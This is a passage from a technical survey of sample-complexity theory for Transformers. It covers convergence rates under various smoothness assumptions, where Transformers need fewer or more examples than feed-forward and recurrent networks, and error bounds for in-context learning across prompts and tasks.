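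For components with s below 1, the formula appears to understate the error, because roughness accumulates when they are composed. For example, √x has smoothness 1/2, but taking the square root twice gives x^(1/4), which has smoothness only 1/4.

The composition assumption is flexible enough to cover some functions that depend on every token. For example, one can count how often a word occurs in a document by adding two numbers at a time. The assumption is hard to check on real data, however, because m is unknown and a function can have many decompositions.

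The model differs from a practical Transformer in several ways. Its attention picks the token with the highest score and multiplies that token's value by the score, which lets the network build polynomials. The position code has one entry for every position, and Gurevych and colleagues leave open whether the usual encoding would work. Training has to find the best fit among all networks with at most a given number of nonzero weights, which includes choosing which weights are zero. The logarithms also make the bound large. For the pairwise example with c = 1, it drops below 1 only at about 9 × 10¹⁹ examples.

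### Uneven smoothness and infinitely long inputs

Takakura and Suzuki go further and let the input be an infinite sequence of tokens. Their target produces an output at every position and is *shift-equivariant*, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Labels have Gaussian noise. The assumption that replaces a finite dimension is that the target is much smoother in some coordinates than in others. Order the coordinates from roughest to smoothest, with smoothness s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ …, and define an overall smoothness s̄ by

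$$\frac1{\bar s}=\sum_j\frac1{s_j} .$$

Up to logarithms, the expected excess risk is then at most of order N^(−2s̄/(2s̄+1)). If D coordinates all have smoothness s, then s̄ = s/D and the bound is the familiar N^(−2s/(2s+D)). If s_j = j², the sum of 1/s_j is about 1.64 even with infinitely many coordinates, so s̄ is about 0.61 and the rate is about N^(−0.55). In a second version of the theorem, which also penalizes functions that vary in several coordinates at once, s̄ is s₁.

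This smoothness assumption is strong. Takakura and Suzuki write the target as a sum of waves, and any wave that varies in coordinate j has size at most 2^(−s_j). With s_j = j², the limit is 1/16 for the second coordinate, 1/512 for the third and 2^(−100) for the tenth. At an accuracy of 0.01, the target can therefore depend noticeably on only two coordinates. Even if the input has infinitely many coordinates, only a few matter, and their number grows only like a power of ln(1/ε) as the required accuracy ε shrinks.

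The more interesting theorem lets the positions of those few coordinates depend on the input. This models language better than fixed positions would, because inserting one meaningless word moves all the important ones. An *importance function*, itself smooth in the same uneven way, ranks the tokens, and the target is smooth in the coordinates after sorting by rank. The network first computes the importance of each token. Attention then selects tokens one at a time in order of importance, using nearly perpendicular position codes to keep track of those it has already selected. The exponent stays the same, and a window of 2V + 1 tokens adds only a factor of (ln V)³. However, the theorem requires the importance scores to differ by a minimum amount.

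As a plausibility check, Takakura and Suzuki divided each of two zebra photographs into 196 patches and masked the patches one at a time. At each step they chose the patch whose removal kept a trained image classifier's confidence in the correct class highest. For the photograph whose results they plot, the classifier was still correct with about 90% of the image masked. The patches masked last were in different places in the two photographs.

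This supports the idea that a few patches can be enough and that their location varies. It is weaker evidence for the smoothness assumption, which requires that changing the other patches hardly ever matters. Each mask was chosen to keep the classifier confident, so the result shows only that some way of removing the other patches does no harm, and it comes from only two photographs.

An infinite-dimensional input does not always allow such a rate. *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory* (2026) studies a recall task whose inputs are probability distributions instead of lists of numbers. There the effective dimension keeps growing with the sample, like (ln N)^(1/(α+1)) for a constant α > 0. Putting this into a rate of the form N^(−1/D) gives, up to constants in the exponent,

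$$\exp\!\big(-(\ln N)^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}\big),$$

which falls more slowly than any power of N. A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. So it is the rapid fading of most coordinates, and not anything about attention, that gives Takakura and Suzuki a power of N.

### Observations that depend on one another

All the results so far require independent examples. Successive sensor readings or days of a time series are not independent, but *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* covers such data if the dependence fades with time, a condition called *β-mixing*. The coefficient β(k) measures how far the joint distribution of the past and the future, separated by k steps, is from what it would be if the two were independent. The theorem covers coefficients that shrink geometrically, like e^(−ck), and those that shrink more slowly, like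 a negative power of k.

The standard way to handle mixing data is to cut the sequence into blocks and use every second one, so the gaps make the remaining blocks almost independent. If the dependence halves with every step, it falls to about one millionth of its initial level after 20 steps, so 100,000 observations yield 2,500 nearly independent blocks of 20. With geometric mixing like this, the block length only has to grow like ln N, where N is the number of observations. The error bound then has the same exponent in N as for independent data and is worse only by a logarithmic factor. If the dependence instead fades like a power of the number of steps, the blocks must be much longer and the exponent gets worse.

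The paper's exponent is only s/(s+D), even for independent data, because its complexity bound is loose. For D = 6 and s = 1, the rate is 0.19 with 100,000 independent examples but rises to 0.33 if each of the 2,500 blocks counts as only one example. Using Lai and Sun's covering bound with the same blocks should restore the optimal exponent under geometric mixing, since the blocks affect only the effective number of examples.

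The table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the factor by which the data must grow to halve the bound.

| | Assumptions | Rate | Attention | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Sun | smoothness s in D dimensions, noisy labels | N^(−2s/(2s+D)) | softmax | 2 × 10¹⁵ times (s = 1, D = 100) |
| Havrilla and Liao | inputs exactly on a D₀-dimensional surface, s ≤ 1, exact labels | N^(−2s/(2s+D₀)) | ReLU | 11 times (s = 1, D₀ = 5) |
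| Shi and Liao | inputs exactly on a D₀-dimensional surface, s ≤ 1 | N^(−2s/(2s+D₀)) | softmax | 11 times (s = 1, D₀ = 5) |
| Shen and colleagues | inputs in a tube around the surface, label depends on the nearest surface point, s ≤ 1, exact labels | N^(−2s/(2s+D₀)) | ReLU | 11 times (s = 1, D₀ = 5) |
| Gurevych and colleagues | label probability composed of functions of K variables | N^(−s/(2s+K)), for misclassification | hard | 16 times (s = 1, K = 2) |
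| Takakura and Suzuki | rapidly increasing smoothness across coordinates, noisy labels | N^(−2s̄/(2s̄+1)) | softmax within a window | 3.5 times (s_j = j²) |
| *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression* | s ≤ 1 in D dimensions, geometrically fading dependence | N^(−s/(s+D)) | softmax | 3 × 10³⁰ times (s = 1, D = 100) |

### Other methods reach the same rates

These rates don't explain why Transformers outperform other networks, because nearly every rate in the table was already known for other methods. *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023) reviews earlier work in which feed-forward networks fitted by least squares match Stone's rate. Havrilla and Liao cite results for feed-forward and convolutional networks whose rates depend on the intrinsic dimension. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation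 function* proves minimax rates for sparse feed-forward networks when the target function is a composition. Takakura and Suzuki note that their rate for fixed positions equals one for convolutional networks, and that their rate for finite inputs equals one for feed-forward networks. With dependent data, feed-forward and recurrent networks have better proven rates than the Transformers in *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*.

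The Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a method from the 1960s that uses no neural network, also adapts to the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on. It predicts by averaging the training labels, with more weight on those whose inputs are nearby.

This agreement is expected. A Transformer can gather all its tokens with one attention layer and then act as a feed-forward network, so it should be able to learn whatever such a network can learn at about the same rate. No method can beat a minimax rate, so two methods that reach it perform equally well up to constants and logarithmic factors. Matching the rate shows that attention does not slow learning on these problems beyond those factors.

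Some of the papers claim that Transformers can be shallower than feed-forward networks. The number of blocks in Havrilla and Liao's construction doesn't grow with the required accuracy, because ReLU attention can multiply two numbers exactly. A well-known construction with ReLU networks needs order ln(1/ε) layers. But the feed-forward parts inside Havrilla and Liao's blocks still have depth of order ln(1/ε) when the inputs lie on a surface, and for s ≤ 1 feed-forward networks of fixed depth can also reach accuracy ε with order ε^(−D/s) parameters. In any case, a shallower network with the same rate doesn't need fewer examples.

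Parameter sharing is a better candidate. Takakura and Suzuki point out that a feed-forward network's parameter count must grow at least in proportion to the length of its input and output, whereas a Transformer uses the same weights at every position. But convolutional networks also share weights, so parameter sharing distinguishes Transformers from only some of the alternatives.

To show a real advantage, a theorem would have to prove that the other method fails on the same class of targets. *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function* does this for neural networks and wavelet estimators, a classical alternative. Under its composition assumption, neural networks reach the minimax rate and wavelet estimators provably do not. Targets whose important tokens change position with the input are a natural place to look for a similar result about attention.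 Takakura and Suzuki show that linear feature extraction cannot follow those changes, but ordinary ReLU networks are not linear, so they might still be able to.

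## Problems on which Transformers need fewer examples than other networks

A proof that attention reduces the number of examples needed must give an upper bound on that number for a Transformer and a higher lower bound for another network learning the same target functions.

Many comparisons between Transformers and other networks are about size or depth rather than the number of examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, prove that a one-layer Transformer can learn to pick out a few tokens by gradient descent. Their negative result for fully connected networks is about width, and a wide network doesn't necessarily need more data, since norm-based bounds can stay small for any number of weights. Yehudai et al. (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought*, compare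 the depth, state size and extra tokens that different models need for one class of reasoning problems, and conclude that no architecture is strictly better than the others. A Transformer's smaller size reduces its VC dimension, which improves the upper bound on the number of examples it needs, but the other network's larger size gives no lower bound on the number of examples that network needs.

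### A few relevant tokens at fixed positions

Suppose the label of a string of T bits depends on only three of them, at positions the learner doesn't know. A single attention head followed by a feed-forward layer can represent any such rule. The head attends equally to the three positions and multiplies their bits by 1, 2 and 4. The bits 1, 0, 1, for example, give an average of (1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 5/3, which the feed-forward layer maps to the label for those bits.

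*Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* proves that heads with bounded norms can represent sparse functions like this one. If the norms are fixed, its covering bound implies that the number of examples grows like ln T, where T is the number of tokens. The query weights also grow like ln T, and accounting for this raises the growth in examples to (ln T)³. Going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens then takes eight times as many examples instead of twice as many, which is still small compared with the 1,000-fold increase in tokens.

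In their main experiment, Edelman and colleagues trained Transformers on random strings of T bits, where the label was the AND of the bits at three fixed, hidden positions. The number of examples needed to reach 100% accuracy on new strings grew roughly like log T. No method can do much better, because each label reveals at most one bit of information. There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100 and 166 million out of 1,000, so identifying the right three takes at least 18 examples in the worst case for T = 100 and 28 for T = 1,000.

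But this result doesn't show that Transformers need fewer examples than other networks, because there is no matching lower bound for other networks. The AND of three bits is 1 exactly when their sum exceeds 2.5, so a linear classifier with a limit on the sum of its absolute weights can also learn it from order log T examples. The Transformers also learned the parity of three hidden bits, which no linear classifier can represent, but there is no matching lower bound for other networks on parity either.

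### Positions that change with the input

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, make the problem harder by letting the relevant positions differ from one input to the next. Each token i consists of d numbers xᵢ and q pointers to positions in the input. The label at position i is

$$y_i=g\big(x_{t_{i1}},\ldots,x_{t_{iq}}\big),$$

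where g is the same unknown function at every position. For example, take q = 1, let g return the number it receives, and let four tokens hold the numbers 5, 2, 7, 3 and the pointers 3, 1, 1, 4. The labels are then 7, 5, 5, 3. In a simpler version all positions share the same pointers, so if every pointer is 3, every label is 7.

Attention can follow such pointers directly. Every position gets a code, a vector of length 1 with order log T coordinates, and any two codes have a dot product of at most 1/2. A head compares the code of the pointer with the codes of all positions. Multiplying the scores by a number of order log T is enough to put nearly all the attention on the match. A one-layer Transformer with q heads therefore needs only slightly larger weights for longer inputs, and its risk is at most of order

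$$\text{approximation error for }g\;+\;R^2qd\,\sqrt{\frac{m\,q(d+q)+q^3+qd^2}{N}},$$

leaving out logarithms. Here m is the number of ReLU units that compute g, and R limits the overall size of the weights. The input length T enters only through the logarithms.

The bound is far from tight. Let g be a linear function with a weight vector of length 1, with q = 1, d = 10 and standard Gaussian tokens. Two ReLU units can compute g, and R² is about 4.1. With all constants and logarithms set to 1, it takes about 207,000 examples for the bound to fall below 1, which is the error of always answering 0. Someone who knew how the labels arise could recover the ten unknown weights from ten examples. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that cutting off large outputs removes the factor R²qd, which would reduce the 207,000 examples to 123.

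The theorem needs q heads because a head returns only an average of the tokens it attends to. If two relevant tokens hold the numbers 1 and 3, their average is 2, the same as for 2 and 2, but the sums of squares are 10 and 8. For a target built from sums of squares, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that a one-layer Transformer with H heads has a risk of at least

$$1-\frac{(q+d)H}{qd},$$

even with unlimited data. For q = 10 and d = 1,000, this rules out nine heads or fewer. For d = 10 it rules out only four or fewer. They also prove that all q heads are necessary when d = 1, but only if attention scores never compare a token's content with a position. If g is just an average, one head is enough. A deeper Transformer could presumably also collect the tokens one layer at a time.

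### Why a feed-forward network learns each position separately

A fully connected first layer receives the input as one list of Td numbers, with separate weights for every position. An example whose pointer is 5 shows how the label depends on token 5 but doesn't help the network learn the weights for token 6, so the network has to learn the same d numbers T times. Attention applies the same value matrix to every token, so what it learns from one example applies at every position.

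The lower bound already holds for the simpler version, with one shared pointer and a linear g. Whatever the width of the network, its worst-case risk is at least

$$1-\frac{N}{Td}.$$

With T = 1,000 and d = 10, a feed-forward network trained on 1,000 examples fails to explain at least 90% of the variation in the labels.

Under weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, training can converge only to networks in which each first-layer unit's weights are a linear combination of the training inputs. In the example, 1,000 training inputs span a 1,000-dimensional subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space. The network's output therefore depends only on the part of a new input that lies in this subspace. That part accounts for a tenth of the label's variance, averaged over pointers and possible targets. The same proof applies to a learner that picks the network with the smallest first-layer weights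 among all those with a low enough training loss.

The theorem therefore depends on both the architecture and how it is trained. The layers after the first can be of any kind, including attention blocks. A first layer that copied all 10,000 numbers, followed by a Transformer, could solve the problem with few examples, but the penalty rules this solution out. The theorem also does not cover convolutional networks, which use the same first-layer weights at every position.

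### What a recurrent network has to remember

A recurrent network reads the tokens in order and updates a state vector at each one. If all positions share the same pointers, the state only has to store the q relevant tokens. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the number of examples it needs then depends on T only through logarithms, as it does for Transformers.

With separate pointers, a later position may need any of the earlier tokens, so the network has to store them all. Reading the input in both directions, as the networks in the theorem do, doesn't remove this requirement. The state must have a width of order T, up to a logarithm that depends on the weights, and some weights must grow roughly like √T. Memorizing N training examples takes weights that grow only like a power of N, so if N is small compared with T, a learner biased toward small weights will memorize the data instead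 of finding the general rule.

The lower bound is T^c examples, where c is an unspecified small constant. If c were 0.1, the bound for a million tokens would be only about four examples. So the theorem shows that the number of examples needed grows with T, but doesn't give a useful estimate of that number. It also applies only to the rule of choosing the smallest weights.

| | Same pointers at every position | Separate pointers for each position |
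|---|---|---|
| One-layer Transformer with q heads | depends on T only through logarithms | depends on T only through logarithms |
| Recurrent network | depends on T only through logarithms | at least T^c, for some c > 0 |
| Feed-forward network | at least of order Td | at least of order Td |

In experiments with q = 1 and d = 10, recurrent and feed-forward networks needed many more examples than Transformers on long inputs with separate pointers. With a shared pointer, the gap between recurrent networks and Transformers was much smaller. The target for separate pointers was a squared error of 0.7, which is lenient because always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Each training step used new examples, so the counts reflect how fast each network trains as well as how much data it needs.

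Some of the advantage comes from softmax. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study labels that depend on one token at a random location. With unlimited data, softmax attention reaches the lowest possible risk, while linear attention, which leaves out the exponentials, cannot. Softmax also does better with limited data, but this result is for the high-dimensional limit and is not a finite-sample bound.

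### Tasks on which recurrent networks need fewer examples

But Transformers need more examples than recurrent networks when the answer depends on a running state. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained networks to add up a list of numbers modulo m, which for m = 2 means deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs succeeded on new strings from the same distribution. For strings of 2 to 10 bits, with only the final answer as a label, a six-layer Transformer needed 549 examples, more than a quarter of the 2,044 possible strings. A one-layer LSTM, a standard recurrent network, needed 21. With strings of up to 20 bits, the LSTM needed 64 examples, and the Transformer failed even with the largest training set tried.

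The form of the training data matters just as much. For addition modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers, when the network wrote out all the partial sums after reading the list, the Transformer needed 1,700 examples and the LSTM 68,100. When it had to give each partial sum as soon as it read the next number, the Transformer needed 2 million examples and the LSTM 80. In the first format, the Transformer can use attention to access the list and the previous sum, while the LSTM has to store the whole list in its memory.

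Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to what the networks reuse. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so what it learns from short strings also helps with long ones. The Transformers seemed to learn a separate solution for each length. When the Transformers wrote out the sums after the list, one Transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as separate Transformers for each length needed in total. The feed-forward network has a similar problem with positions.

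*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar failure on sequences of permutations of three objects. A Transformer fitted the training sequences but not new ones, while two recurrent models handled sequences of 1,000 steps.

These experiments don't prove a lower bound on the number of examples Transformers need. For bit strings of fixed length T, hard attention can average all the bits, and about log₂ T small layers can turn the average into the right answer. Such a network has order log T parameters. The VC bound of Yang and colleagues implies that, at a fixed accuracy, order (log T)³ examples are enough for a learner that finds a network of this size with no training errors. The failures are therefore better evidence about which solution training finds in a much larger network than about how much information the examples contain.

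### Comparison with practical data

The pointer problem is artificial, and *Statistical Separations* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2025) calls it a "toy task" in its abstract. The input includes the pointers, in a code that matches the position codes. In real text, a model has to work out from the content which earlier words matter. The lower bounds also use independent Gaussian tokens, which no state can summarize. Text is partly predictable, so a recurrent network may need a much smaller state than the theorem requires.

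Language models still seem to use attention for this kind of lookup. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with recurrent layers. The hybrid matched the original Transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The replaced layers could attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the hybrid kept the other attention layers, so the result favours a mixture of attention and recurrence, not recurrence alone.

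Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, found that the hybrid gave the correct next token a probability about 3.9% higher for content words and 2.4% higher for function words such as "the". Its advantage almost disappeared on long repeated passages, where the next token can be copied from earlier text. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, while the Transformer was better at closing brackets. Among smaller models with about a billion parameters, those with attention beat a purely recurrent one on copied text, which is the closest match in real text to what the pointer theorems predict.

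Recurrence can also help when data are scarce. *The Von-Neumann State-Space Transformer for neural decoding* (2026) compares a Transformer with a recurrent model on recordings of brain activity, both with about 150,000 parameters. On the smallest dataset, when the training context was lengthened from 16 to 128 steps, the share of variance explained fell from 0.61 to 0.57 for the Transformer and rose from 0.60 to 0.68 for the recurrent model. On the larger datasets, both models' performance levelled off.

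## Learning from many tasks: examples per prompt and number of tasks

The bounds so far describe models that learn a function by adjusting their weights. A language model can also learn with its weights fixed, by inferring the task from examples in its prompt. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers*, Ching, Popescu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini five chess openings, each paired with a landmark (the London System with Big Ben, for instance), and asked which landmark goes with the Italian Game. The model returned "Colosseum".

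### A prompt as one training example

The tools of the earlier sections still apply if we treat a whole prompt as a single training example. For each prompt, draw a function f at random from a distribution over tasks, then draw n + 1 inputs of d numbers each and label them with f, possibly with noise. The prompt contains n labelled pairs and one more input, the query, whose label the model has to predict. With Γ such prompts, each from its own task, the empirical risk minimizer is the Transformer F with the lowest value of

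$$\frac1\Gamma\sum_{\gamma=1}^{\Gamma}\Big(F\big(x_1^{\gamma},y_1^{\gamma},\ldots,x_n^{\gamma},y_n^{\gamma},x_{n+1}^{\gamma}\big)-y_{n+1}^{\gamma}\Big)^2 .$$

*Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) treats learning from many tasks as ordinary regression with N = Γ, the number of tasks, so the oracle inequality for squared loss still applies. The resulting error bounds have a *within-prompt term*, which falls as the number of examples per prompt, n, grows, and an *across-task term*, which falls as Γ grows.

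Suppose every task is a constant, f(x) = a, where a has a standard normal distribution and the labels have noise of variance 1. The best prediction from four labels is 0.8 times their average, and its mean squared error is 0.2. A learner who doesn't know the factor 0.8 can estimate it by least squares from Γ = 100 training prompts, which adds about 0.012 to the error. More tasks can remove the 0.012, but only longer prompts can reduce the 0.2, which would fall to 0.1 with nine labels.

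Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error in the same way for any distribution of tasks. The best predictor is the *posterior mean*, which averages f(x) over all tasks, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt. No amount of pretraining can bring the error below that of the posterior mean. Wakayama and Suzuki also train the model to predict every label in a prompt from the pairs before it, much as language models predict every token. For a Transformer that averages m learned features over the examples with equal weights, the across-task term is then of order m/(nΓ) + 1/Γ, ignoring logarithms. With m = 1,000, n = 100 and Γ = 1,000, this is 0.011, whereas m/Γ, the usual error term for m parameters, is 1. The 1/Γ term remains because all examples in a prompt come from the same task.

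A prompt with n = 100 and d = 2 contains 302 numbers. If we knew only that the answer depends on these numbers with smoothness 1, the error would shrink at the rate Γ^(−1/152), and halving it would take 6 × 10⁴⁵ times as many prompts. The theorems below give much faster rates because the Transformer only has to learn an estimation method, and good estimation methods can have short formulas.

### Softmax attention as a kernel estimator

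One such method is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which predicts a weighted average of the labels in the prompt:

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp(-\|x-x_i\|^2/h^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\|x-x_k\|^2/h^2)}\;y_i .$$

The *bandwidth* h controls how fast the weights fall with distance. Take the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 with labels 1, 4, 9 and 16, the query x = 2.2 and h = 1. The squared distances are 1.44, 0.04, 0.64 and 3.24, so the weights are 0.134, 0.545, 0.299 and 0.022, and the prediction is 5.36. Each label is the square of its input, so the correct value is 4.84. With h = 0.3 the estimator predicts 4.01, close to the nearest label, 4. With a very large h it predicts the plain average of the labels, 7.5.

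A single softmax head can compute this. Expanding the square, as in Shi and Liao's construction, leaves example i with the score (2x·x_i − ‖x_i‖²)/h². Suppose each token holds x_i, x_i² and y_i. The query vector (4.4, −1) and the keys (x_i, x_i²) then produce the scores 3.4, 4.8, 4.2 and 1.6, and their softmax gives the weights above. The values are the labels, and a mask excludes the query's own token, which has no label. The anchor points and their values come from the prompt here, so the same parameters work for every function.

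Without the squared lengths, the scores would be 4.4x_i, and the head would put 99% of its attention on the input 4, the farthest from the query. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) avoids this by assuming that all queries and keys have length 1. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) instead adds nonlinear coordinates to the tokens first, which gives an exact result for inputs of any length.

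Pretraining can adjust the bandwidth h to the tasks, because h is part of the model's weights. According to *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (2024), minimizing the pretraining loss of one softmax head amounts to choosing h. Pretraining cannot adjust a bandwidth this way in linear attention, because rescaling the scores leaves the relative weights of the labels unchanged.

A small h keeps the average local but leaves fewer labels to average. For s ≤ 1, the best compromise is h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), the cell width from the argument for Stone's rate, which gives the minimax rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)). For s = 1, d = 2 and n = 100, h is 0.32, about ten examples contribute, and the within-prompt term is 0.1.

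### How many tasks the bounds require

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, build the whole estimator from five blocks, with ReLU attention in the first four and softmax attention in the last. The early blocks compute the squared distances, which takes up to nd heads. The inputs lie uniformly on a D₀-dimensional surface, the labels are exact, and s is at most 1. The risk of the empirical risk minimizer is then at most of order

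$$n\,d^3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nd\Gamma)}{\Gamma}}\;+\;n^{-2s/(2s+D_0)}(\ln n)^{1+3D_0/2}.$$

For D₀ = 2, the exponent of the logarithm is 4. Even with a constant of 1, the second term falls below 1 only when a prompt has more than 2 × 10¹¹ examples.

The first term is probably also loose. The model has on the order of nd³ parameters, so the oracle inequality should give nd³/Γ up to logarithms, without the square root. In simulations on a sphere with 400 training tasks, the test error fell as the prompts got longer, even though the first term of the bound grows linearly in n.

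Shen, Hsu and colleagues also compared the attention weights of trained models with a Gaussian kernel. The average correlation was 0.86 for prompts with four examples and 0.67 for prompts with 32. Any attention that favours nearby examples would correlate with the kernel to some extent, so these correlations are better evidence for local averaging in general than for this formula.

Kim and colleagues use regression on learned features instead. A feed-forward network turns each input into m numbers φ(x), and one linear attention layer predicts

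$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\varphi(x_i)\Big)\cdot G\,\varphi(x),$$

where G is a learned m × m matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, the average of y_iφ_j(x_i) estimates the target's coefficient on feature j, and G can be close to the identity. Otherwise G corrects for the overlap between features. The targets are random combinations of B-splines (smooth piecewise polynomials) with independent coefficients, the inputs are spread over the whole cube, and the noise is bounded. The risk is then at most of order

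$$m^{-2s/d}+\frac{m\ln m}{n}+\frac{m^2\ln m}{\Gamma}.$$

The model has to estimate m coefficients from n examples and the m² entries of G from Γ tasks. With enough tasks, the best m is of order n^(d/(2s+d)), which is ten features in the running example. The last term of the bound is then 100/Γ, ignoring its logarithm. If tasks are scarce, a smaller m is better and the error is of order Γ^(−s/(s+d)), which is 0.22 for Γ = 100.

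Using the same G for every prompt adds error. For lines through the origin, f(x) = ax, with inputs uniform between −1 and 1, one exact label determines a, but this layer still has a relative squared error of about 0.8% with 100 exact labels. This is because its weights contain the average of x² over all prompts, which differs from the average in the current prompt. The construction in *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention layers that compute the powers of x exactly, and it ends with the same kind of layer.

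Ching and colleagues avoid the problem with a Transformer that fits a polynomial by least squares to the prompt's examples near the query. In the four-point example with the query x = 1, the correct answer is 1. The Nadaraya–Watson average is 1.90, because all the other inputs lie on one side of the query and have higher labels. A straight line fitted with the same weights gives 0.97. With polynomials of high enough degree, this method reaches the minimax rate for every s above 0.

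Three blocks compute the distances and weights, and order ln n blocks compute the powers. Another order ln n blocks perform gradient descent, using linear attention to sum the examples' contributions. Each step reduces the remaining error by a constant factor. If each step halves the error, seven steps bring it below 1% of its initial value.

The width of the blocks doesn't depend on n, so the whole Transformer has only order ln n parameters. Standard network constructions that store one function to the same accuracy use order n^(d/(2s+d)). Here the weights contain only the method, and the prompt contains the data. The across-task term is of order

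$$\frac{(\ln n)^3+\ln n\,\ln\Gamma}{\Gamma}.$$

The table gives the number of tasks at which each across-task term equals the within-prompt term of 0.1, for s = 1, n = 100 and d = 2 (or D₀ = 2). It leaves out constants, logarithms and powers of d.

| | Method | Attention | Smoothness and labels | Across-task term | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Hsu and colleagues | kernel average | ReLU, then softmax | s ≤ 1, exact | n/√Γ | 1,000,000 |
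| Kim and colleagues | learned features | linear | s > 0, noisy | n^(2d/(2s+d))/Γ | 1,000 |
| Ching and colleagues | local polynomials | linear | s > 0, noisy | 1/Γ | 10 |

The differences in the last column are less certain than they look. Including the logarithms raises the entry of 10 to about 1,300, even with a constant of 1, and the parameter count raises it further. For s = 1 and d = 2, each block in Ching and colleagues' construction has 11,850 parameters. If an unspecified constant is 1, the construction uses six blocks for n = 100. These have about 71,000 parameters in total, so W/Γ falls to 0.1 only at 711,000 tasks. For a sphere in three dimensions, the factor d³ raises the entry of 1,000,000 to 7 × 10⁸.

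The advantage of a short formula is clearer for long prompts. With a million examples per prompt, the within-prompt term is 0.001, and the three methods need about 10¹⁸, 10⁹ and 3 × 10⁶ tasks, respectively. The last figure includes logarithms.

Ching and colleagues' experiment used far more tasks than this theory requires. They trained a 12-block Transformer with linear attention on 32 million prompts from two million random functions of three variables. With 15 to 35 examples per prompt, it had a lower error than local cubic regression tuned by cross-validation. This is likely because the Transformer had learned what functions from this distribution typically look like, which cubic regression doesn't take into account.

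### Lower bounds in n and Γ

A programmer who knows s could write the local polynomial estimator into the weights by hand and reach the within-prompt rate with no training tasks. The tasks in the table are therefore needed to select a good Transformer from a large class. Kim and colleagues' lower bound for this setting has no term in Γ. The worst-case error of any method is at least of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), however many tasks it trains on, because earlier tasks don't reveal the new task's coefficients.

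Γ does matter when the tasks share features that nobody knows in advance. Suppose m of these features approximate every target as well as m B-splines approximate a function of smoothness s, but the features themselves have only smoothness τ < s. The lower bound is then of order

$$n^{-2s/(2s+d)}+(n\Gamma)^{-2\tau/(2\tau+d)} .$$

The second term is the error of estimating one function of smoothness τ from all nΓ examples together. With τ = 1/2 and the other numbers as before, it is 0.22 for a single task and falls to 0.1 at ten tasks. Kim and colleagues' upper bound for the same problem has an across-task term of order

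$$\frac{m^{1+(s+d)/\tau}}{\Gamma},$$

up to logarithms. This is 10⁷/Γ in the example, so it takes 100 million tasks to reach 0.1. The number of tasks that the problem really requires could be anywhere between ten and 100 million, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether any method attains the lower bound.

With enough tasks, though, the error of 0.1 is below 0.22, the minimax rate without pretraining for an unknown function of smoothness 1/2. Pretraining lets the model learn good features from the training tasks instead of from the prompt, and the gain can be even larger if the tasks share a low-dimensional structure.

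Fixed features can also be a disadvantage, for example when each target is flat except for a spike whose position changes from task to task. A network trained on one task can concentrate its features around the spike, but a pretrained model needs features everywhere. Kim and colleagues point out that no fixed set of features achieves the minimax rate on such targets. This limit doesn't cover a Transformer that uses the prompt to choose among its features, so Kim and colleagues go too far in extending it to every method that doesn't update its weights for the new task. Cheng, Guo and Hambly (2026), in *Transformers with Signatures*, construct a softmax Transformer that runs the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero. Its within-prompt error is of order 1/n plus approximation errors, even for some kinds of dependent examples. The construction specifies the weights, so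 the bound has no across-task term.

### Unknown smoothness and shifted tasks

The best bandwidth depends on the smoothness s, which differs across real tasks. Ma and colleagues pretrain a softmax Transformer on a mixture of tasks with several values of s. They prove that a large enough model pretrained on enough tasks reaches the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for the s of each new task, without being given s. For d = 2 and n = 100, this rate is 0.1 for s = 1 and 0.03 for s = 3. In a second version, the model also adapts to the number of directions in which the target varies.

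Their proof uses the posterior mean, which gives more weight to the values of s that fit the examples better. Wakayama and Suzuki show that, with finitely many types of task, the uncertainty about the type vanishes exponentially fast as the prompt gets longer. If two types are equally common and each example triples the odds of the right one, the wrong type has a probability of about 0.4% after five examples.

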